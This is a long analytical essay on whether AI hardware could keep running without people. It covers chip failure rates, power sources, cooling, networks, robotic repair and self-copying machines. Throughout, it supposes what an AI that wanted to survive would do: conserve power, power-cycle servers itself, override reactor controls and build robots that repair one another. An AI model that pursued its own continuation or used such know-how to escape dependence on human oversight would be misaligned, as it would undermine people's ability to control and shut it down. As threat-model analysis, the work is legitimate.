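Some faulty chips keep working, which makes them harder to deal with. A chip may run slowly and hold up every other chip in the job, or it may produce wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. In a training run at Meta, staff took several hours to several days to trace each case to a particular machine. An unattended site would need software to trace these faults, or its answers would slowly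 become less reliable.

### What Meta's interruptions do and don't measure

The most widely quoted failure rate comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta reported every unexpected interruption during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The yearly rates in the table are simple extrapolations, and the server rate assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Cause | Interruptions | Equivalent yearly rate |
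|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 6.1% of GPUs |
| GPU memory | 72 | 3.0% of GPUs |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 2.0% of GPUs |
| Other server parts, such as power supplies and network cards | 21 | 6.9% of servers |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | |
| Software bugs | 54 | |
| Unplanned maintenance and the rest | 41 | |
| **Total** | **419** | |

Meta's table lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The table's counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake.

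In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov combined the first two rows into an annual failure rate of about 9%. This may overstate permanent failures because it counts interruptions, and some of those GPUs may have worked again after a restart. The figure could also be too low for the long run, because the H100 was new and its chips had had little time to wear out.

Meta also reports that the job needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. This is good evidence that software can keep a large job running when parts break. The data centre may still have needed more than three repair visits, because automation can drop a faulty server from a job and leave the repair for later.

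### Fleet data from 2025 and 2026

Newer reports help separate interruptions from dead chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in a cluster that trained a Korean language model. In 55 days, the operators recorded 17 failures, ten of them with a GPU error code. Those ten work out to 13% of GPUs a year, which is higher than Meta's figure. Yet for all ten, Nvidia's prescribed first response was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Servers contain a small management computer that can cut and restore their power remotely, so an AI with access to it could take all these steps without a robot.

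Restarting doesn't always work, though. Lablup's software went through 12 rounds of automatic retries, with 73 attempts in all, and got the job running again in a third of the rounds. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job. A few bad machines can therefore raise the failure rate for a whole cluster, and software can stop using them. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar policy on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, where machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again even after repair. Engineers there cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by dealing with recurring faults.

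Meta's reliability has improved too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. The paper lists 678 interruptions, which would take about 74 days at that rate if each server had eight GPUs. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 205 of them, equivalent to roughly 3% of the GPUs having such a fault each year. The true figure may be nearer 5%, because the paper classes some GPU faults as problems with the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server.

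Li and colleagues cite the highest failure rate for whole machines, an IBM figure of 2–5% a month, which compounds to 22–46% a year. IBM found that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor, so a reboot would not have fixed them.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of the 1,168 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time on average, with staff on hand to reboot them. One memory fault produced errors for 17 days because no monitoring system had alerted staff to reset the GPU.

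The whole of Delta went down eight times in that period, never because of a GPU. The network caused three of the outages and the file system caused two. Two more were for maintenance, and the other followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply. If staff had not restored the file system the first time it failed, more than a thousand healthy GPUs might have sat idle. Failure rates for single chips don't include shared faults like this.

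### Accounting life and physical life

People who say that accelerators last only a few years are often talking about their economic value. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, Tully (2026) presents an investment firm's argument that the hardware may be worthless in as little as three years. A chip loses its value when a newer one does the same work with less electricity, even if the old one still works.

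Companies also have to choose a period over which to write off the cost of their servers, but this period is not a measurement of when chips break. theCUBE Research lists three or four years for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2017, and six years for all three by 2024. Amazon has since shortened the period for AI equipment to five years because it thinks this hardware may have a shorter life, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*.

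A stronger claim is that heavily used GPUs physically last one to three years. Shilov reported it from an unnamed architect at Google and said he couldn't verify the source. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced it to the kind of interview that pays experts by the hour, and noted that the architect gave no actual failure rate. He contrasted it with Google's statement that some of its eight-year-old TPUs are still running at full use. Fintool quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying that the company has never retired a working A100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020. Both companies benefit from making their hardware sound durable, but TPUs that have run for eight years would be hard to explain if three were the maximum.

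The longest detailed record is for Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 of its GPUs installed before 2016. About 22% had a recorded failure, and the failures clustered around an age of three and a half years. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, takes an average GPU life of 2.8 years and a failure rate of 0.3 a year from the same machine. At a constant rate of 0.3 a year, only 12% of the GPUs would have lasted seven years. That is hard to reconcile with the 78% that had no recorded failure, even though staff removed some GPUs before they could fail.

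The Titan supercomputer lasted nearly seven years partly because staff kept replacing its GPUs. It held 18,688 GPUs at a time but used over 30,000 in total, so staff must have installed more than 11,000 replacements. Many of the failures had the same cause. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains that GPUs began to fail in 2016 because silver sulphide was corroding a particular resistor on their circuit boards. GPUs that were further from the cool air, or did more work, failed sooner. Every board of that design had the same weak part, so this was a common-cause failure that developed over years. An unattended AI that relied on a single model of GPU would run the same risk.

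### Working out the decay

If the 9% annual failure rate holds and every failure is permanent, the share of accelerators still working after *t* years is 0.91ᵗ, which falls to half after about 7.3 years. That is slightly longer than the five to seven years AI Impacts gives for a GPU's lifespan.

With 91% of accelerators surviving the first year, a server has a 47% chance (0.91⁸) of keeping all eight, so more than half of the servers would have at least one dead accelerator. If software could use only servers with all eight working, an AI would lose more than half of its computing power within a year, even though only 9% of its chips had failed.

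Software can be designed to keep using a damaged server. If a model fits on four accelerators, a complete server can run two copies of it, and a damaged one can still run one copy as long as any four accelerators work and can communicate. The last column shows how many servers could run at least one copy.

| Years | Accelerators working | Servers with all eight | Servers with at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
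| 1 | 91% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 10% | 97% |
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 86% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.05% | 38% |
| 20 | 15% | almost none | 2% |

Other server parts can also fail, and a broken power supply or motherboard may disable all eight accelerators. In the Llama 3 run, such parts caused interruptions at a rate of about 7% of servers a year. If those faults were permanent too, the share of servers with at least four usable accelerators would be 60% after five years and 18% after ten.

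Some designs make it harder to work around a dead chip. Google wires its TPUs together in a fixed pattern, so a failed chip can leave a gap in the middle of a group. *LUMION* (2025) finds that operators of such systems must either keep many spare chips or send data by longer routes, which causes congestion that can cut performance by as much as half. That loss would be acceptable for an AI whose only aim was to keep running.

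How long the accelerators would last depends heavily on their failure rate. At 3% a year, close to the figure for Meta's newer job, half would still work after 23 years, but at the rate in *GATE*, half would fail within 2.3 years. These calculations don't account for ageing, and nobody has tracked a large fleet of modern accelerators for ten years. Titan's failures peaked in the middle of its life, so a failure rate that stays low for three years could then rise suddenly. An AI could delay this rise by running its chips cooler and at lower voltage, though even spare boards in storage can corrode.

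### Computers designed to go without repair

Microsoft tested a data centre without staff in Project Natick. In 2018, it lowered a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers to the seabed off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Dry nitrogen filled the cylinder, and seawater cooled it. Microsoft raised it after about two years and reported that the servers had failed at one eighth of the rate of a comparison group on land. Later figures showed six failures among 855 servers in the sea and eight among 135 on land, or about 0.3% and 2.8% a year.

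With so few failures, the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen had prevented corrosion and that the servers benefited from having nobody around to knock them. If so, some failures in ordinary data centres happen because people work there. If 0.3% of the servers failed each year, 97% would still be running after ten years, though two years of data can't show when they would start to wear out. These were also ordinary servers, which run much cooler than racks packed with modern accelerators.

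The cylinder still got its electricity by cable from the shore, so it ran without repair workers but depended on the people who ran the grid. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it was no longer building undersea data centres. A Chinese company, Highlander, has since installed some commercially off China's coast.

Satellites can generate their own power. In the right orbit, their solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time, radiators release their heat into space, and only the thrusters need fuel. In November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 GPU and soon used it to train a very small language model. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with TPUs in early 2027 as part of Project Suncatcher, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

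Radiation is the obvious threat to chips on a satellite. Google fired protons at one of its TPUs and found that the memory, the most sensitive part, began to behave irregularly at a dose of 2,000 rads. It expects a shielded satellite to receive 750 rads over five years, so the memory would reach that dose after about 13 years. Chin and colleagues estimate that solar panels would also lose 20 to 40% of their output in the first decade, and they propose software that takes on smaller tasks as its hardware ages. Their evidence comes from simulations of an underwater vehicle, but the same method would suit a satellite.

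A satellite's orbit also limits how long it can last. At an altitude of about 550 kilometres, drag from the thin air brings down a satellite without working thrusters within roughly five years. Higher satellites stay up longer, but they need to avoid collisions, and operators on the ground currently supply much of the tracking data they use to do so. If people disappeared, a well-designed satellite could outlast nearly every data centre on Earth. But satellites provide only a tiny part of the world's computing power so far, and an AI on board could do little on the ground once the receiving stations lost power.

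### How soon the grid would fail

A power grid would keep running at first without people. When demand rises, generators spin slightly slower, and automatic governors respond within seconds by letting in more steam, gas or water. A central computer also adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds. These systems could follow ordinary changes in demand for some time, and demand would fall as factories stopped.

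Trouble would start with the first fault that the automatic systems couldn't contain. The American and Canadian blackout of August 2003 suggests how quickly it could spread. Early in the afternoon, an alarm program failed at an Ohio utility, and its operators did not realise that their information about the grid was out of date. Within an hour, overloaded power lines began to sag into trees and switch off. About two hours after the alarms stopped, the failure cascaded across the region and cut off some 50 million people. Operators elsewhere were still working, but the day was hot and demand was heavy. On a mild day, a grid might run for much longer.

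Coal-fired stations would be among the first to stop. Many have enough coal outside for two months or more, but workers with bulldozers usually push it onto the conveyor belts, and the hoppers inside hold only about a day's supply. Gas would keep arriving as long as wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors kept working. The pipes hold enough gas for a few hours to a few days.

Most American nuclear reactors run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings. A Canadian reactor set a record in 2021 by running continuously for 1,106 days, but its operators were using machines to refuel it throughout. An unattended reactor would probably shut down before it ran out of fuel. Its safety systems stop it when an important measurement goes out of range, and a collapse of the surrounding grid would usually force it to stop. Restarting it would require people, or an AI that could override the controls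 and carry out the physical checks.

Hydroelectric stations are better placed to run unattended because they need no fuel, and companies already run many of them from distant control rooms, with visits only for maintenance. Debris may clog the water intakes, or a small oil leak may trigger a shutdown, but with luck a station could run for months or even years. Its electricity would still have to reach a data centre along power lines. Without the trimming that utilities do every few years, trees could grow into those lines, and storms would bring down some lines sooner.

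Popular accounts often predict that everything would stop within days or weeks. These predictions are guesses. They are plausible for the public grid, since so much of it would have to keep working at once, but they don't apply to a site that can disconnect from the grid and power itself. The newspaper column *The Straight Dope* guessed that most of North America would lose power within 24 hours of a zombie attack and that few sites would have power after a week. The sceptic in the discussion of Byrnes's essay said the chips would last two weeks at most.

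### Which power sources could last longest

An AI that wanted to survive would use as little power as possible, so the last column below is for a single site or generator serving a small load. Its entries are informed guesses, except where they follow from a stated stock of fuel.

| Source | What would probably stop it | Time without visits |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Empty hoppers | About a day at full load, days at low load |
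| Gas turbine | Loss of gas, and after that wear | Days to weeks; a year or more if gas kept coming |
| Nuclear reactor | Automatic shutdown | Hours to months; about two years at most without refuelling |
| Diesel backup | Empty tanks | One to three days at full load; months at very low load |
| Wind | A fault that needs a technician | Months for a typical turbine |
| Hydroelectric | Debris, oil leaks or a shutdown | Weeks to a few years |
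| Solar with batteries | Failed electronics or worn batteries | Several years, perhaps more than a decade |

Data centres with their own gas turbines would need the pipeline to keep delivering gas. If it did, the turbines would eventually be due for inspection. Manufacturers typically call for an inspection of the combustion parts after 8,000 hours or more (at least 11 months of continuous running) and of the hottest parts after about 24,000 hours (2.7 years). A turbine can keep running after an inspection is due, but any cracks would go unnoticed.

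Backup generators could power a site for much longer if the AI reduced its demand. Suppose a 100-megawatt site has 40 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts, each with its own tank and enough fuel for 48 hours at full power. If the AI cut its demand to 1 megawatt, one generator could supply that for about 109 hours, allowing for lower efficiency at part load. Used one after another, the 40 generators would last about six months. None would run long enough to need an oil change, which is usually due after 250 to 500 hours. This assumes that every engine starts when needed and that the fuel does not spoil, though untreated diesel can go bad in six to twelve months.

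Solar panels need no fuel. They typically lose about half a per cent of their output each year, so after 25 years they would still produce about 88% of their original output, not counting dirt and storm damage. The inverters, which convert the panels' current for ordinary equipment, wear out sooner, often within 10 to 15 years, but a large site has many of them. A site that started with 20 inverters and lost 10% of those remaining each year would have two left after about 22 years.

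Batteries would probably set the limit. Lithium-ion cells lose capacity with age as well as use, and large installations usually come with a warranty of 10 to 20 years. An AI could still run on solar power during the day after its batteries were too weak to last the night. But it would have to shut down every evening and restart every morning, and the repeated heating and cooling would strain the solder in its chips.

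In 2025, the recycling company Redwood Materials and the data-centre company Crusoe opened a small solar-powered data centre in Nevada, with about 2,000 GPUs and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. If each GPU, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the batteries can power the full load for 21 hours. Nobody has published a test of how long such a site would run if its staff left. Most data centres have no comparable solar and battery system, so an AI running in one of them would have to obtain and connect panels before its other power ran out.

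### Cooling and networks

Cooling would fail when the power did, but it could also fail sooner. Many data centres cool their water by evaporating part of it and replace what they lose from the public mains. Mains pressure would drop within a day or so of a blackout as tanks emptied. Filters clog with dust over months. Pump and fan bearings typically last five years or more in continuous use, and most sites have spare pumps and fans already connected.

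A small load makes cooling much easier. If only 1% of the servers were running, the AI could use ones spread throughout the building, and fans and outside air might be enough to cool them, at least in a cool climate. Liquid-cooled racks would still need coolant in good condition.

The network inside the building would probably outlast the chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites measurements from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month, or about 0.7% a year. *MCCL* (2026) is more pessimistic, estimating that if the average link lasted five years, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour. Alibaba's rate implies that the average link lasts about 30 times as long as *MCCL* assumes. A single broken link matters much more to a training run that uses every GPU together than to thousands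 of separate copies of a finished model.

The connections between sites are more fragile. Light fades as it travels through optical fibre, so long routes on land need amplifiers roughly every 80 to 100 kilometres. The huts that house them draw power from the local grid, with batteries or a generator as backup. Once the grid failed and the backup ran out, the route would stop carrying data even if the cable was undamaged. Undersea cables have the same weakness, because stations on shore power the amplifiers on the seabed.

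People cause most of the network cable cuts that crews now repair, by digging on land or by dragging anchors and fishing gear at sea. Without people, cuts would become rarer, but the power would fail long before that made much difference. Each surviving site would then be disconnected from the others unless it had a satellite link.

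## Whether robots can do the repair work

Many of the faults that would stop an unattended site are small, such as a clogged filter, a worn bearing or a dead power supply. A technician with the right part can often fix one in an hour or two. Robots in working data centres already do a few of a technician's easy jobs, but people help when a robot gets stuck.

### What technicians do

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, holds its technicians responsible for the average time to detect a fault and the average time to repair it, according to a job advertisement, Duke Capital Partners' *Data Center Operations Technician*. Software does much of the detecting. The repairs range from pressing a button to rebuilding a pump.

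| Task | What robots have done | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a frozen server | Software usually does it remotely; at some Meta sites a mechanical finger presses the button on small computers | In use |
| Move racks, keep the inventory | Wheeled robots do both at several Meta sites | In use |
| Look for leaks and warning lights | Wheeled and four-legged robots patrol; people check some results | In use |
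| Swap network cables | Two-armed robots do some of this, more slowly than people | Supervised trial |
| Push loose components back into place | Wheeled robots with one arm do this at a Meta site | Trial |
| Clean and refit optical transceivers | Microsoft has built robots for it | Prototype |
| Replace a chip, memory or power supply | Start-ups are developing robots for it | Prototype |
| Wire the densest AI racks | Too difficult for the robots Meta has tried | Not shown |
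| Mend a coolant leak | Robots can spot the puddle | Detection only |
| Service switchgear | Motorised tools pull out a circuit breaker once a worker has attached them | Needs a person |
| Overhaul pumps and generators | No public demonstration of the whole job | Not shown |

Replacing an accelerator in a liquid-cooled server takes many steps. The technician shuts the server down, disconnects its cables and coolant hoses, slides it out and opens it. The technician then undoes the cooling plate's screws in a set order, lifts out the chip's module, cleans the surfaces and applies fresh heat-conducting material. Next, the technician inserts the new module without bending its contacts, tightens the screws with the right force, reconnects the hoses and checks for leaks. If a robot did each of ten such steps correctly 95% of the time, it would complete the job without a mistake only about 60% of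 the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

A robot could avoid the delicate steps by swapping the entire server. At an ordinary site, people can then repair the faulty server on a workbench. An unattended site would lose up to seven working accelerators with each failed one, unless software could keep using the damaged server.

Fixing coolant leaks and maintaining switchgear are harder still. To fix a leak, a technician has to close the right valves, drain that part of the loop, replace a hose or seal, refill the loop, let out the air and test it under pressure. Switchgear is the set of cabinets that connect and disconnect a site's electricity. Before technicians clean and test the breakers inside, they make sure the circuit is dead, because a mistake can cause an electrical explosion. Losing a robot would be less serious than losing a person, but the explosion could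 also cut off the site's power permanently.

### Meta's trials

In August 2026, Wired reported on robot trials that Meta had not made public, based on anonymous interviews with current and former employees. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) describes Wired's findings in detail. At Altoona in Iowa, where Meta usually tries out new technology, two two-armed robots have been working on cabling since June 2025. They were made by Watney Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that demonstrated a laundry-folding robot before turning to data centres early that year. At the Prometheus campus in Ohio, robots from the Swiss company ABB, each with four wheels, a scissor lift and a six-jointed arm, put components back in position. Meta is also testing whether an arm from the Canadian firm Kinova can switch servers off and on or cut their power.

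People supervise the Watney robots, which are still slower than a technician. Bai reports that those involved nevertheless find the results promising. Workers complain about the time the robots spend charging. Other makers have worked on this problem. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech published a video of a humanoid robot changing its own battery in about three minutes.

Meta's older inventory robot, which now also inspects faults, has more basic problems. Its camera is greyscale, so it can't tell a green light from a red one. It also struggles with corners and with cables on the floor. Meta has few of these robots and moves them between buildings, which requires someone to open the doors and steer by remote control. A colour camera and automatic doors would cheaply solve some of these problems. But at a site without people, a robot caught on a cable would stay there until another robot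 freed it.

The cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems is a more serious limit, and Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped to handle it. A former employee told Wired that engineers had always designed the equipment so that human hands could fix it in five minutes, and that redesigning everything would take time.

The most widely repeated figure from these trials is one technician's estimate that, if the tests succeeded, the robot could take over up to 80% of some people's workload. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) keeps both conditions, that the cable-swapping system succeeds and that the figure applies to some roles. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* warns that robots could replace 80% of the human roles before long. Information Age says such tasks fill 80% of many workers' days. These versions all seem to go back to one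 person's guess about an unfinished test. Even if the guess is right, an AI without people would still need the remaining 20% of the work done, which probably includes the hardest jobs.

Helen Oleynikova, who runs a company developing repair robots for data centres, told Wired that the industry had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." She has no obvious reason to belittle the technology as a whole, though she might want to play down her competitors' progress. Meta declined to comment on the trials and says it needs more skilled workers.

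### Changing the data centre to suit robots

Robots do better when engineers design the equipment for them. Tape libraries, which Information Age mentions as an early example, have used machines to fetch backup tapes for decades. Every cartridge has the same shape and every slot a known position, so the machine doesn't need general-purpose skills. Some companies apply the same idea to optical fibre, selling cabinets in which two built-in robots plug and unplug hundreds of connections.

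Microsoft wants to extend the principle to much more of the data centre. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, define a self-maintaining system as one in which software can control robots that maintain the hardware automatically. They started with the network, building simple robots that replace fibre cables and clean and refit transceivers, the small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light. The software that runs the cloud service would also direct the repairs. It could, for example, move traffic off the neighbouring cables before a robot reached between them, so that an accidental knock did no harm. Hong and colleagues expect this to shorten repairs and reduce the number that cause new failures.

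Cables make repairs especially difficult for robots. Microsoft Research describes them as delicate and overlapping, so they often hide the part a robot is trying to reach, and they bend when the robot touches them. Hong and colleagues would rather build several kinds of small robot for specific tasks than imitate a person. Data Center Dynamics quotes them as saying that neither a humanoid shape nor a hand-like gripper "is suitable for most tasks in the data center", and that the work is only beginning.

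Other operators are trying robots for more limited tasks. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) describes tall, narrow robots that move around a Google data centre doing set tasks, and Amazon robots that process used hardware, which extended the hardware's useful life by one to two years. Recovering parts from old servers is useful practice for a site that would have to rely on salvaged parts. According to Fortune (2026), data centre customers want four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot to inspect and map sites as well as guard the perimeter.

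How quickly designs could change depends on how long existing equipment stays in use. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that operators replace servers after about 41 months on average, so robot-friendly servers could in principle spread within a few years. Buildings last much longer, and 27% of respondents worked in data centres more than 15 years old. Pumps and switchgear in those buildings would probably still need people to repair them.

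A task-specific robot that cleans transceivers can't free a jammed valve or replace a motor in another robot. An operator like Microsoft can send a person to do these odd jobs, but an AI on its own would need a different robot for each one, or some that could do almost anything. Paul Golding of the chip maker Analog Devices says more and more customers want humanoid robots to run their data centres, partly because they could then keep the buildings hot and dark. His company sells parts to robot makers, so he may be overstating the demand.

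### How much operators would let AI decide

A self-maintaining site also needs software that can act on sensor data. Donnellan and colleagues asked more than 600 operators which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI.

| Decision | Share who would allow it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Analyse sensor data or rank alarms | 71% |
| Predict when maintenance is due | 65% |
| Adjust settings, such as cooling temperatures, within fixed limits | 31% |
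| Change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 16% |
| None of the options | 9% |

The share who would allow configuration changes was 14% in 2025, and the two-point rise could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. Over the same year, the share who would allow AI no role rose from 6% to 9%. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the caution to reports of AI errors elsewhere and expect opinions to change as operators gain experience with specialised tools. More than half of the respondents have trouble finding qualified staff, which gives them a reason to automate.

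The survey measures willingness to let software make decisions, so it provides no evidence about what robots can do, but it does bear on how long an AI could run without people. If everybody disappeared, an AI would no longer need permission to open a circuit breaker, but the breaker would need a motor that the AI could control over a network. Operators who don't trust AI with such equipment have little reason to install the motor or the network connection.

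Julie Toth, an economist, told Information Age that some human supervision will always be necessary because sites contain hazards such as the diesel for backup generators. Automatic fire suppression deals with part of that danger, but a person or a machine would have to refill the system after it went off.

### Brooks's argument about touch

The objection about touch in the debate between Cotra and Lee comes from Rodney Brooks's essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). The usual way of building general-purpose robots, which companies including Tesla and Figure hope to use, is to train humanoids largely on video of people at work. Brooks expects this to fail because video records hand movements but not the sensation of touch.

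Brooks thinks the touch information missing from video is essential. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He describes an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbles and takes about four times as long, although their sight and muscles work normally. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and compress them. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch, so he doubts that collecting more video will make up for the missing information.

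The match experiment may be weaker evidence than it seems. The person eventually lit the match, and a robot that takes four times as long could still be useful at a site where it can work all night. Surgery also offers some support for the common reply to Brooks that other sensors could substitute for touch. For more than 20 years, surgeons using the da Vinci robot felt almost none of the forces on its instruments and learned to judge tension by eye when stitching tissue.

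Robots have also learned fine work without a sense of touch. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a pair of cheap robot arms to open a small plastic cup and to slot a battery into place, which is fairly similar to seating a memory module. With cameras as their only external sensors, the arms succeeded 80–90% of the time after about ten minutes of human demonstrations for each task.

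In both cases the cameras could see the work, because a surgeon clears the area before stitching and the battery lay in the open. But a technician finds a plug behind a bundle of cables by feel, so touch is likely to matter most in the crowded racks that Microsoft and Meta already find difficult. Engineers could put small cameras on the robot's wrists or leave more space in the rack. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger against robots in today's data centres than in purpose-built ones.

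Brooks also warns that large walking robots are dangerous when they fall, and advises people to stay at least three metres away. A fall at an empty site wouldn't hurt anyone, but it might wreck a server. Data centres have flat floors, so robots there could use wheels, which would avoid most of the problem. Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have wheels.

### Demonstrations and independent tests

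Robot makers report impressive results, but they choose the tasks and which attempts to publish. In November 2025, Figure said its humanoids had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and had loaded over 90,000 metal parts for welding. In the same month, the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and that another had folded unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

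Outside testers have found much lower performance. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in their own laboratory. Over more than 300 attempts at everyday tasks, the robot completed about 42% of each task on average. In a contest that Stanford researchers organised that year, simulated robots attempted 50 household tasks. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partial success.

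Much of the gap exists because engineers had prepared Figure's robots for one job, while the Pennsylvania group gave its robot tasks without any special training. So robots could do well on a repair they had practiced many times but badly on a fault nobody had foreseen. Robot software is improving quickly, and these 2025 scores may already understate what the best models can do. But none of the tests involved a live server, where a failed repair can break something else.

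Price is a smaller obstacle. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000, with a battery that lasts about two hours. The American-Norwegian company 1X announced a household humanoid at $20,000 in 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids that year. Angelo (2026) reports a forecast that yearly shipments of all robots will double to 1 million by 2030.

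A data centre would not need many robots. At the 9% yearly failure rate that Shilov derived from Meta's Llama 3 run, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 25 accelerator failures a day. If a robot took four hours to replace each one and worked 16 hours a day, allowing for charging, seven robots could replace them all, and a few more could deal with the other server faults. A dozen robots at $20,000 each would be a trivial expense for a site that costs billions of dollars. The difficulty is making robots that can do the repairs and remain in working order.

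### When robots have to repair each other

Robots break down too, and without people other robots would have to mend them. Let *m* be the number of hours of repair work that a robot needs for each hour it works:

m = working hours needed for one repair ÷ working hours between breakdowns

Suppose a site's servers need 100 hours of robot work, and each hour a robot works creates *m* hours of robot repair. If robots also do the repairs, the first 100 hours create 100*m* hours of repair, which create another 100*m*² hours, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the total is 100 ÷ (1 − *m*) hours, and the share spent on the servers is 1 − *m*. At *m* = 0.2, the robots spend a fifth of their working time repairing each other, and the site needs 125 robot hours instead of 100. At *m* = 1 or more, repairs would take up all the robots' working time, so adding robots doesn't help.

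Makers of humanoids rarely publish the time between breakdowns, so any value of *m* for them is a guess. Figure said the forearm failed most often in its BMW robots, but gave no failure rate. The best independent figures are for older, rougher machines. In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) examined 15 models of search-and-rescue and military robots and found only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Manufacturers of factory arms, which are bolted to the floor and repeat the same movements, commonly claim tens of thousands of hours.

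The table gives *m* for two repair times: four hours for a skilled repairer and 24 hours for a slow robot that needs several attempts. The middle rows assume a 16-hour working day.

| Robot | Working hours between breakdowns | *m* with 4-hour repairs | *m* with 24-hour repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field robots in the 2005 study | 6–20 | 0.2–0.67 | 1.2–4 |
| Breaks down once a week | 112 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
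| Breaks down once a year | 5,840 | 0.0007 | 0.004 |
| Factory arm, on makers' claims | 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

Lee gives a robot that breaks down every week as an example of one not worth buying, but weekly breakdowns alone would not stop a group of robots that could repair one another from keeping itself running. Even if each repair took 24 hours, the robots would have 79% of their working time left for other jobs. Each robot would also be out of action for a day and a half after every week of work, so on average about 65% of the whole fleet would be available for other jobs. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could manage with ones that broke down weekly by constantly repairing or replacing them.

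The value of *m* covers only the breakdowns that robots can repair. If they can't repair one breakdown in 20, a robot that breaks down weekly would last 20 weeks on average, and one that breaks down yearly would last 20 years. The breakdowns robots can't repair may therefore matter more than how long their repairs take. These would probably include damage to the small motors and wiring of the hands, which robots would need to make the repair.

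Robots in space are a useful comparison because sending a person to repair them is expensive. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reviews what they have achieved. Dextre, a two-armed robot on the International Space Station, has replaced batteries and cameras while people on the ground controlled it. Other spacecraft have docked with ageing satellites to keep them in service. None of these missions has shown a robot repairing a disabled maintenance robot, or making hundreds of repairs a year as reliably as an orbital data centre would require. When a gripper on the station's main arm wore out in 2017, astronauts went outside and replaced it.

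Every repair that needs a new part reduces the stock of spares. If each breakdown uses one spare motor or joint, a dozen robots that each fail once a year will need 120 parts in a decade, which would fit in a storeroom, but if each fails every week they will need more than 6,000. The robots could take some parts from broken machines, but the component that fails most often would be worn in those machines too.

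## Whether replacement chips and machines could be made without people

An AI that could only repair its machines would eventually run out of motors, pumps and chips. To last longer, it would have to make new ones and replace the machines that make them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can, in principle, build a complete copy of itself. Nobody has built one that does this from raw materials, and computer chips would be the hardest part to make.

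### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

An old argument holds that no machine can copy itself. To do so it would need a full description of itself, and since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's design avoids this. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe how his first version, the kinematic machine, would work:

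1. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and reads from a memory tape which part it needs next.
2. It picks up a part, tests whether it is the right one, and throws it back if it isn't.
3. It joins the right part to the ones it has already assembled.
4. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its own tape onto the new machine's blank tape.
5. It switches the new machine on.

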